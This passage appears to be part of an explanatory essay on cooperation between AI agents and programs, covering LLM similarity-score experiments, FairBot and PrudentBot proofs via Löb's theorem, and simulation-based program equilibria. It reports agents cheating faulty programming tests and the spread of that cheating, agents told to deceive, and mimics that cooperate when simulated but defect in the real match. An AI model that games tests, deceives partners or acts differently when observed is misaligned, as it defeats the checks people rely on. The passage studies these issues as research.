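A similarity score is useful only if it helps predict how the partner will play. To see whether models took this into account, Kundu and colleagues told five models which of ten tests the score came from. Seven were existing benchmarks, covering subjects such as personality, moral dilemmas and expert-level academic questions. In another, each model had to say how it would play the same game at different similarity scores. In the last two, an external process tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, and the score was how often the two sequences matched.

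The source of the similarity score made little difference to Gemini and Claude, which cooperated about as much on the basis of coin tosses and die rolls as on other tests. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the random scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random sequences matched completely. GPT-5.4 mini did not rely on any score. Kundu and colleagues compare cooperation based on random matches to people's greater willingness to help a stranger who shares their birthday.

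A random score can't keep out mimics. Copies and mimics are equally likely to score high, so β equals 1 − α. The ratio β/(1 − α) is then 1, which is above the invasion threshold of 1 − c/b whenever c is positive.

A genuine benchmark may have the same weakness. A mutant that answers questions about personality, morals or mathematics exactly as residents do, but defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, will score as high as they do, so again β equals 1 − α. The test of what an agent says it would do in the game comes closest to measuring the relevant behaviour, but it detects a mimic only if the mimic's answers match how it later plays.

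### An accidental mimic

Kundu and colleagues did not build a defecting mimic to test this, so their experiments don't measure β directly. But GPT-5.4 mini, which defected at every similarity score in the earlier experiment, may have acted as one. The five models also played each other using scores calculated from their actual answers to four benchmarks. On personality, moral choices and decision theory, every pair of models scored between 62% and 99%, which would often be high enough for the other models to cooperate with GPT-5.4 mini.

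The average payoffs suggest that this is what happened. In one version, models rated each other's similarity from their explanations of their answers to a personality test, and the average payoff in the games that followed was 1.80. If GPT-5.4 mini always defected, this is the highest average the group could reach, and only if the other four models always cooperated, including with GPT-5.4 mini. If each model played every other model and one copy of itself, GPT-5.4 mini would have averaged 2.6 and the others 1.6.

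In Kundu and colleagues' comparison of cooperation mechanisms, scores based on answers to moral or personality questions rank second, just above mediation, in which players delegate their moves to a third party. The ranking uses average payoffs, which can be high even when one type exploits the rest by defecting. In an evolving population, that type would spread.

Agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, was much lower. With scores based on it, the models almost always defected, and the average payoff was only 1.02. This measure protected the other four models from GPT-5.4 mini but also prevented them from cooperating with each other.

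### When the models judge similarity themselves

For Humanity's Last Exam, the average payoff rose from 1.02 to 1.62 when the models estimated their similarity themselves. Each model saw another model's answers and explanations, but not its own, and judged how similar the other model was to itself. These ratings were much higher than the rate at which the models' answers agreed.

Explanations seem to account for much of the generosity in the ratings. Ratings fell consistently when models were shown only each other's answers, but were about as high with explanations alone as with both. A mimic might therefore raise its score by giving explanations familiar to the judging model, even if it reaches different answers. The ratings also varied more with the judging model than with the model being judged, which suggests they would work poorly as a recognition check.

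Agents can also infer similarity from experience. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that agents built on foundation models converge to stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they plan optimally. In their theory, an agent is uncertain about its own decision procedure and learns about it by deliberating. If its partner has behaved similarly, the agent treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the partner will cooperate too. Meulemans and colleagues call the resulting solution an embedded equilibrium.

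The agents judge similarity from a complete record of past games, either with each other or with the same third parties. A long record is harder to imitate than a score stated in a prompt. But a mimic would still pass the similarity check if it behaved like its partner throughout the record and then defected in the last game, just as a mimic can complete a handshake before defecting.

### The same model on both sides

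A simpler approach is to tell a model that its partner is another instance of the same model. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told thirteen models only this about their partners. The instances couldn't communicate and played each game once. A score of 0 meant they did as well as in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, and a score of 1 meant they reached the best joint outcome.

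In the Prisoner's Dilemma, most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. This is only weak evidence that they recognised the value of playing a copy, because two agents choosing moves at random would score 0.5 in the donation game. All thirteen models also had the same information about their partners, so the scores don't measure the effect of that information. Gemini 3.5 Flash did much better overall, reaching the best joint outcome in five of seven types of game.

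Playing a copy was a disadvantage in games where the players had to choose different actions. Several smaller models scored below −0.5 in these games, close to the worst possible result, because both instances tended to pick the same action. The clones in the 2020 tournament avoided this problem by using differences in their free sections to decide who would name 3 first, but Sinishaw and colleagues gave their instances no such differences.

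In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models to separate the effects of shared identity and shared reasoning. Models cooperated as much with a stranger as with another instance of themselves when the partner's choices were correlated with their own. Their apparent self-recognition therefore depended on whether they expected the partner to choose as they did.

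It is more sensible for an agent to condition cooperation on how similar its partner's policy is to its own than on whether they are the same model, because instances of one model can follow different policies and different models can follow the same one. But this also lets a mimic exploit the agent without impersonating a particular model, if it can persuade the agent that their decisions are correlated.

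### Programs written by one model under different instructions

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write programs that could read each other's code before playing. One of their agents was a similarity-based cooperator modelled on the work of Oesterheld and colleagues. The main contest was between three other types of agent, all running on the model Kimi K2. One type aimed only to maximise its payoff. Another had the same aim but was told to avoid deception and exploitation, and the third was told to deceive when it would help.

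In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each program played ten rounds. The agents then saw their opponent's code and wrote a new program, until each agent had written ten. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not do substantially better than them. The first programs inspected their opponents' code the most. Later programs relied more on past moves, often using variants of tit-for-tat.

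Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate selection among the three types. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of only cooperative agents and populations of only deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to their opponent, the agents that only maximised payoff displaced the other two types. All the agents had the same underlying model, so comparing models would have identified all of them as copies.

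They also tested whether language models could judge a program's behaviour from its code, by having them predict whether each of 239 strategies would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. People had written these programs for research on the repeated game, so the error rate could be higher for programs designed to mislead the reader.

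### Instances with different inputs

Instances of one model may also stop acting alike when their instructions are identical but their experiences differ. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated, but 94% did so after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The models' weights never changed, so two instances may still be copies in the strict sense and would probably act alike if they had seen the same things, but agents that meet in practice often haven't. Cheating on a test isn't the same as defecting against a partner, and some models were harder to influence. Claude Opus 5.5 reported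 the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Still, an instance whose context has turned it into a defector could pass a check that compares only weights. Clearing the context may restore much of the likeness. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again within the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The 70% fell to 39% when a fresh instance took over with only the previous agent's written notes.

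## Conditioning on what the partner will do instead of what it is

An agent could try to predict its partner's next move and cooperate only if it expects the partner to cooperate, instead of checking whether the partner is a copy.

The simplest program of this kind runs its partner's code and copies the resulting move. But if both players submit this program, each copy keeps running the other in an endless loop, and neither returns a move. A program can avoid the loop by searching for a proof about what its partner will do instead of running the partner's code, or by occasionally cooperating without running that code.

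### FairBot

FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues described in 2014, takes the route of proof:

- If there is a proof that my partner cooperates with me, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about what programs do. Vladimir Slepnev first showed, in an unpublished draft, that two FairBots cooperate.

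Most people expect the programs to defect, since each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen. After a few minutes of discussion, around 95% predicted that the searches would fail and the programs would defect.

### Löb's theorem

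A consistent proof system of the kind Gödel studied can't prove, for every statement, that if the statement is provable then it is true. That would let it prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed is impossible. According to Löb's theorem, the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only when it can also prove S itself. To prove S, it is therefore enough to prove that S would be true if it were provable.

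The statement that two FairBots cooperate is of this sort, because a proof of it makes them cooperate. For two FairBots with different source code, let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so if A is provable, B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
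2. Suppose there is a proof of "A and B". Then A and B are each provable.
3. By step 1, A and B are both true. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 rely only on the two programs' code, so Peano arithmetic can prove them too. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem avoids the endless loop by using a sentence that refers to itself. Critch and colleagues outline the argument for programs like FairBot, using a sentence S that states, in effect, "If S is provable, the FairBots cooperate." If S is provable, the system can prove both S and that S is provable, so it can prove that the FairBots cooperate. The FairBots then find this proof and cooperate. This shows that if S is provable, the FairBots cooperate, which is what S states. We have therefore proved S, so the FairBots cooperate.

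### Rewordings, defectors and tangled code

The proof doesn't depend on the exact wording of the two FairBots' code. A designer can add a space, rename every variable or use another programming language, and the new program will still cooperate with the old one. Two FairBots written independently would also cooperate, unlike two independently written CliqueBots. FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different formal systems, provided that both systems can prove everything in some common system strong enough for the argument.

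This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because FairBot tests behaviour imperfectly. It accepts only partners whose cooperation it can prove, so it misses some cooperators.

Suppose a mutant copies nearly all of FairBot's code but always defects. The statement that it cooperates with FairBot is false, and a sound proof system doesn't prove false statements. FairBot therefore finds no proof and defects, so the mutant earns 0. Disguising its code doesn't help the mutant, because disguise can only make true statements harder to prove. The false acceptance rate β is 0, as it is for CliqueBot.

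FairBot errs only by defecting against programs that would cooperate with it, which it does when their code is too complicated to analyse. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it rewards designers for making their programs' cooperation easy to verify.

The outcome depends on which move the program tries to prove. Critch and colleagues also studied a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Two such programs defect against each other, by the same argument with the moves swapped, even though the program sounds more generous than FairBot. It is also easy to exploit. If it considers only proofs of up to ten characters, it will cooperate even with an unconditional defector, because no proof of defection is that short. If the limit is longer, a mimic could still exploit the program by making its own code so complicated that any proof of its defection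 would exceed the limit.

### PrudentBot and neutral variants

FairBot also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, so they are neutral variants in a population of FairBots. If they drift above two-thirds of the population, defectors can invade.

To exclude unconditional cooperators, a check has to establish how they treat an agent that doesn't deserve cooperation. PrudentBot does this by requiring two proofs before it cooperates:

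- The partner cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The partner defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

Barasz and colleagues proved that programs of this type need some such reference to a third party to cooperate with FairBot and defect against unconditional cooperators. An agent that considers only how its partner treats it can't do this, because both kinds of partner provably cooperate with it.

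The proof about DefectBot needs stronger axioms. Showing that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires showing that FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove every statement, including that one, so PrudentBot has to assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. With this assumption, it cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, which it couldn't do otherwise.

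In a population of PrudentBots, an unconditional cooperator loses 1 in every encounter with a resident, while residents earn 2 from each other, so selection removes it. But FairBot is a neutral variant, because it and PrudentBot cooperate with each other. In a population of 1,000, a single FairBot has one chance in a thousand of replacing every PrudentBot by drift. Unconditional cooperators could begin to drift only after that, and each would have about 1.5 chances in a thousand of reaching two-thirds of the population. A few new unconditional cooperators also slow the spread of FairBots, since PrudentBot earns 3 from each of them and FairBot only 2.

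If the extra proof lowers PrudentBot's payoff by k per encounter, PrudentBot does better than FairBot only while unconditional cooperators make up more than k/c of the population, or 1% if k is 0.01 and c is 1. PrudentBots tend to keep unconditional cooperators rarer than that, so selection may favour FairBot until the cooperators become more common again. Critch and colleagues suggest studying how such populations evolve when searching for proofs lowers payoffs.

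A mutant can also pass PrudentBot's test by defecting if its partner's text is exactly DefectBot's and cooperating with everyone else. PrudentBot accepts this mutant, but a reworded DefectBot can get 3 from it in every encounter. This exact program is unlikely to arise by chance, but a designer could write it in two lines.

Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. Like FairBot, it can't be exploited by programs that decide solely by proofs about behaviour. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can exploit JustBot, because JustBot cooperates with that program while the program defects.

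### Is it wise to defect against unconditional cooperators?

Barasz and colleagues think so. They give the example of someone with a cold who must decide whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it doesn't, so in a sense it is cooperating. Nobody feels obliged to return the favour, because the virus would behave the same way whatever the person did.

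In the podcast episode *49* (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld was less sure that this applies to programs by skilled opponents. Such an opponent might submit an unconditional cooperator half the time and, the other half, a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with unconditional cooperators. PrudentBot would earn 3 against the first and 0 against the second, averaging 1.5, while FairBot would earn 2 against both.

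Filan replied that people in real tournaments do submit naive programs, which are worth exploiting. Oesterheld agreed, guessing that perhaps 30% of tournament entries fundamentally don't work. The better choice therefore depends on who is likely to have written the partner. The case for PrudentBot is stronger in an evolving population, where mutations produce unconditional cooperators.

### Proofs of limited length

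FairBot as defined above isn't strictly a program, because no algorithm can always determine whether a proof exists. A real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studied a version that considers only proofs of up to k characters.

If k is too small, two of these programs find no proof and defect. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that the programs cooperate whenever k is above some threshold. This works because the proof they need gets longer much more slowly than the limit as k increases. The proof has to include k, but k takes only about 20 binary digits when it is a million and 30 when it is a billion.

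The two programs needn't have the same code or the same limit on proof length. Critch's result covers any two programs that each cooperate once they find a short enough proof that the other will cooperate, provided that both limits are high enough. Each program has to allow longer proofs for partners with longer code.

Finding the proof could still take far too long. Critch and colleagues' example program tries every string of characters in alphabetical order, so the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ strings of 20 characters. Checking them all at a billion per second would take hundreds of times the age of the universe.

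The theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, though. If designers have the programs check the right proof first, both can finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjectured that an ordinary computer could run two such programs with existing proof software, but left building them as an open problem.

It is less clear whether PrudentBot has a practical version. Barasz and colleagues say all their results carry over to limited proofs with suitable settings. Critch and colleagues doubt that existing results in logic are enough to establish this, and list a bounded PrudentBot among their open problems. The difficulty is that PrudentBot may have to prove that another program's proof search fails.

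Critch and colleagues also devised a program that needs to prove less than FairBot does. It cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its partner's. When the partner is a copy, "I cooperate" and "my partner cooperates" are the same statement, so the proof is trivial. The program also cooperates with FairBot, and defectors can't exploit it.

### Simulating the partner

Proofs may be impractical if the partner is a large neural network. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that only has to run its partner:

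- With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the partner.
- Otherwise, simulate the partner playing against this program and copy its move.

When two of these programs meet, each may simulate the other, which simulates the first, and so on. But every program in the chain cooperates immediately with probability ε, so the chain eventually ends. Each earlier program then copies the cooperation it sees in its simulation, so both players cooperate.

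Now suppose a mutant cooperates with this program with probability q. The simulation and the real match are separate random draws, so the resident cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. With b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.05, the mutant earns

3(0.05 + 0.95q) − q = 0.15 + 1.85q.

| Mutant cooperates | Resident cooperates | Mutant earns | Resident earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 1.82 | 1.80 |
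| 50% | 52.5% | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| 0% | 5% | 0.15 | −0.05 |

The more often the mutant defects, the less it earns. Even a mutant that defects one time in ten does worse than residents, which earn 2 from each other. For an unconditional defector, ε is the false acceptance rate, so the earlier invasion threshold applies and ε must be below 1 − c/b. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same limit, 2/3, for these payoffs with 1 added to each.

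In practice, ε should be much lower than that, because it determines how much residents lose to each defector. But lowering ε lengthens the chain of simulations, which averages 19 at ε = 0.05 and 99 at ε = 0.01. According to Filan's interview, a program could save time by first checking whether its partner is of the same kind and, if so, skipping the simulations.

Like FairBot, this program cooperates with unconditional cooperators. Oesterheld told Filan that unconditional cooperators are hard to detect because the program would need to know whether its partner would still cooperate if the program defected. A program makes only one move on given inputs, so it isn't clear what the partner should be responding to in that imagined case.

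### Games with more players

With three players, a program would need to simulate two partners. Each simulated program would then start two more simulations with probability 1 − ε, or an average of 1.9 when ε is 0.05. After ten levels there would be about 600 simulations on average, and the process might never end. Simulating only one partner, chosen at random, doesn't always solve the problem, because a partner that defects may have started the conflict or may be punishing the third player.

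Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solved the problem in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) by making the simulations stop together. Every program receives the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, the program makes an opening move. Otherwise, it removes that number and passes the rest of the list to the programs it simulates. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.03. The real programs run simulations with a list starting at 0.31, and those run simulations with a list starting at 0.03. Because 0.03 is below ε, all the programs in this last set make their opening moves and simulate nothing further.

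Each level resembles a round of a repeated game. A program can look back over several levels and punish a partner that defected at any earlier one, whereas Oesterheld's original program responds only to the last move. Cooper and colleagues proved that such programs, if they share a list, can support any achievable outcome that gives each player more than their threat point. This nearly matches what Tennenholtz proved for programs that compare source code.

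The result is weaker if each program has its own random numbers. Suppose two players can punish a third only by acting together, and the third defects rarely and at random. The two run separate simulations, so one may see the third defect while the other sees it cooperate. Cooper and colleagues proved that simulation without shared random numbers can't support every outcome that comparing source code can. The problem largely disappears in games where each player's move adds a fixed amount to every payoff, as in the donation game.

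### Programs that behave differently when simulated

A simulation is useful only if the partner behaves in it as it will in the real match. A mimic that can tell the two apart, perhaps from the clock or the list of functions currently running, can cooperate whenever another program simulates it and then defect in the match. It passes every time, so β is 1. In Cooper and colleagues' model, programs can't tell whether they are being simulated because they receive the same kinds of input either way, but on a real computer they might be able to.

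A proof gives better protection here. If a mimic's move depends on the clock, FairBot can require a proof that the mimic cooperates whatever the clock shows, and no such proof exists. Searching for proofs also avoids running the partner's code, which can be dangerous. In the 2020 tournament, MeasureBot rewrote a program that simulated it. A simulator therefore needs to isolate its partner's code and limit its running time.

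Neither method helps if the partner plays a different program from the one it has shown. Both also become harder to use when time is short. Filan took part in a tournament that required short programs and disqualified any that ran too long. Many entrants simply searched their opponent's code for a string that signalled cooperation. Oesterheld recalled that in an earlier tournament, around 2014, the winning program seems to have contained words that other programs treated as a tag for cooperation, but defected anyway.

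Language models could predict what a program will do faster than a proof can, but they make mistakes. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's tests, models were significantly less accurate on programs that made random choices. Agents told to deceive also sometimes wrote programs that included feints, which the other agents never did. If a language model replaced the proof, β would no longer be 0, and designers could search for programs that the model misjudges.

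### Do the different programs cooperate with each other?

Designers who use different methods could still write programs that don't cooperate with one another, as happens with CliqueBots. Oesterheld tested this by working out how FairBot, PrudentBot, the simulating program and Critch and colleagues' conditional program treat one another. With one adjustment to PrudentBot, every pair of these programs cooperates, but CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

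FairBot and the simulating program cooperate for much the same reason as two FairBots. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program does too, because it either copies FairBot or cooperates without simulating it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the simulating program cooperates, so the existence of such a proof would imply that the program does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists.

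The adjustment is necessary because the simulating program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. If PrudentBot requires proof that its partner always defects against DefectBot, it rejects the simulating program. With ε = 0.05, PrudentBot then earns 0.15 and the simulating program loses 0.05, when both could have earned 2 by cooperating. They cooperate if PrudentBot accepts any partner that provably defects against DefectBot at least 95% of the time. But PrudentBot then also accepts mutants that cooperate with defectors up to 5% of the time.

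### Reciprocity

Agents often can't read each other's code. Oesterheld expects this to be usual, since designers may have secrets to protect. But if the same agents meet repeatedly, they can respond to what their partner has already done, as tit-for-tat does. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes tit-for-tat as a self-reinforcing norm that can support cooperation in a repeated game.

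Suppose another round follows each one with probability w. Two tit-for-tat players then earn 2/(1 − w) each on average, while an unconditional defector earns only 3 in total from tit-for-tat. The defector does worse if w is above 1/3, or in general if

**w > c/b.**

The simulating program satisfies a condition of the same form, with 1 − ε, the chance that it runs another simulation, in place of w, the chance of another round. This lets it use reciprocity in a game that the players play only once. Oesterheld designed it with this similarity to tit-for-tat in mind.

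Agents that really play repeated rounds don't need to predict anything. An agent can also identify unconditional cooperators by defecting once, perhaps in round 20, and seeing whether its partner responds. But reciprocity gives no protection when there is no later round in which to respond.

The table shows what each mutant earns from a resident when b = 3 and c = 1. Residents earn 2 from one another, so a mutant that earns more than 2 can invade and one that earns exactly 2 is neutral. The figures assume that agents run the code they display and that FairBot and PrudentBot find the proofs they need. The tit-for-tat figures are per-round averages in games that last four rounds on average.

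| Residents' method | Defecting mimic | Harmless rewording | Unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: comparing source code | 0 | 0 or −1 | −1 |
| Identity: comparing tags | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Behaviour: FairBot | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Behaviour: PrudentBot | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Behaviour: simulation with ε = 0.05 | 0.15 | 2 | 2 |
| Reciprocity: tit-for-tat | 0.75 | 2 | 2 |
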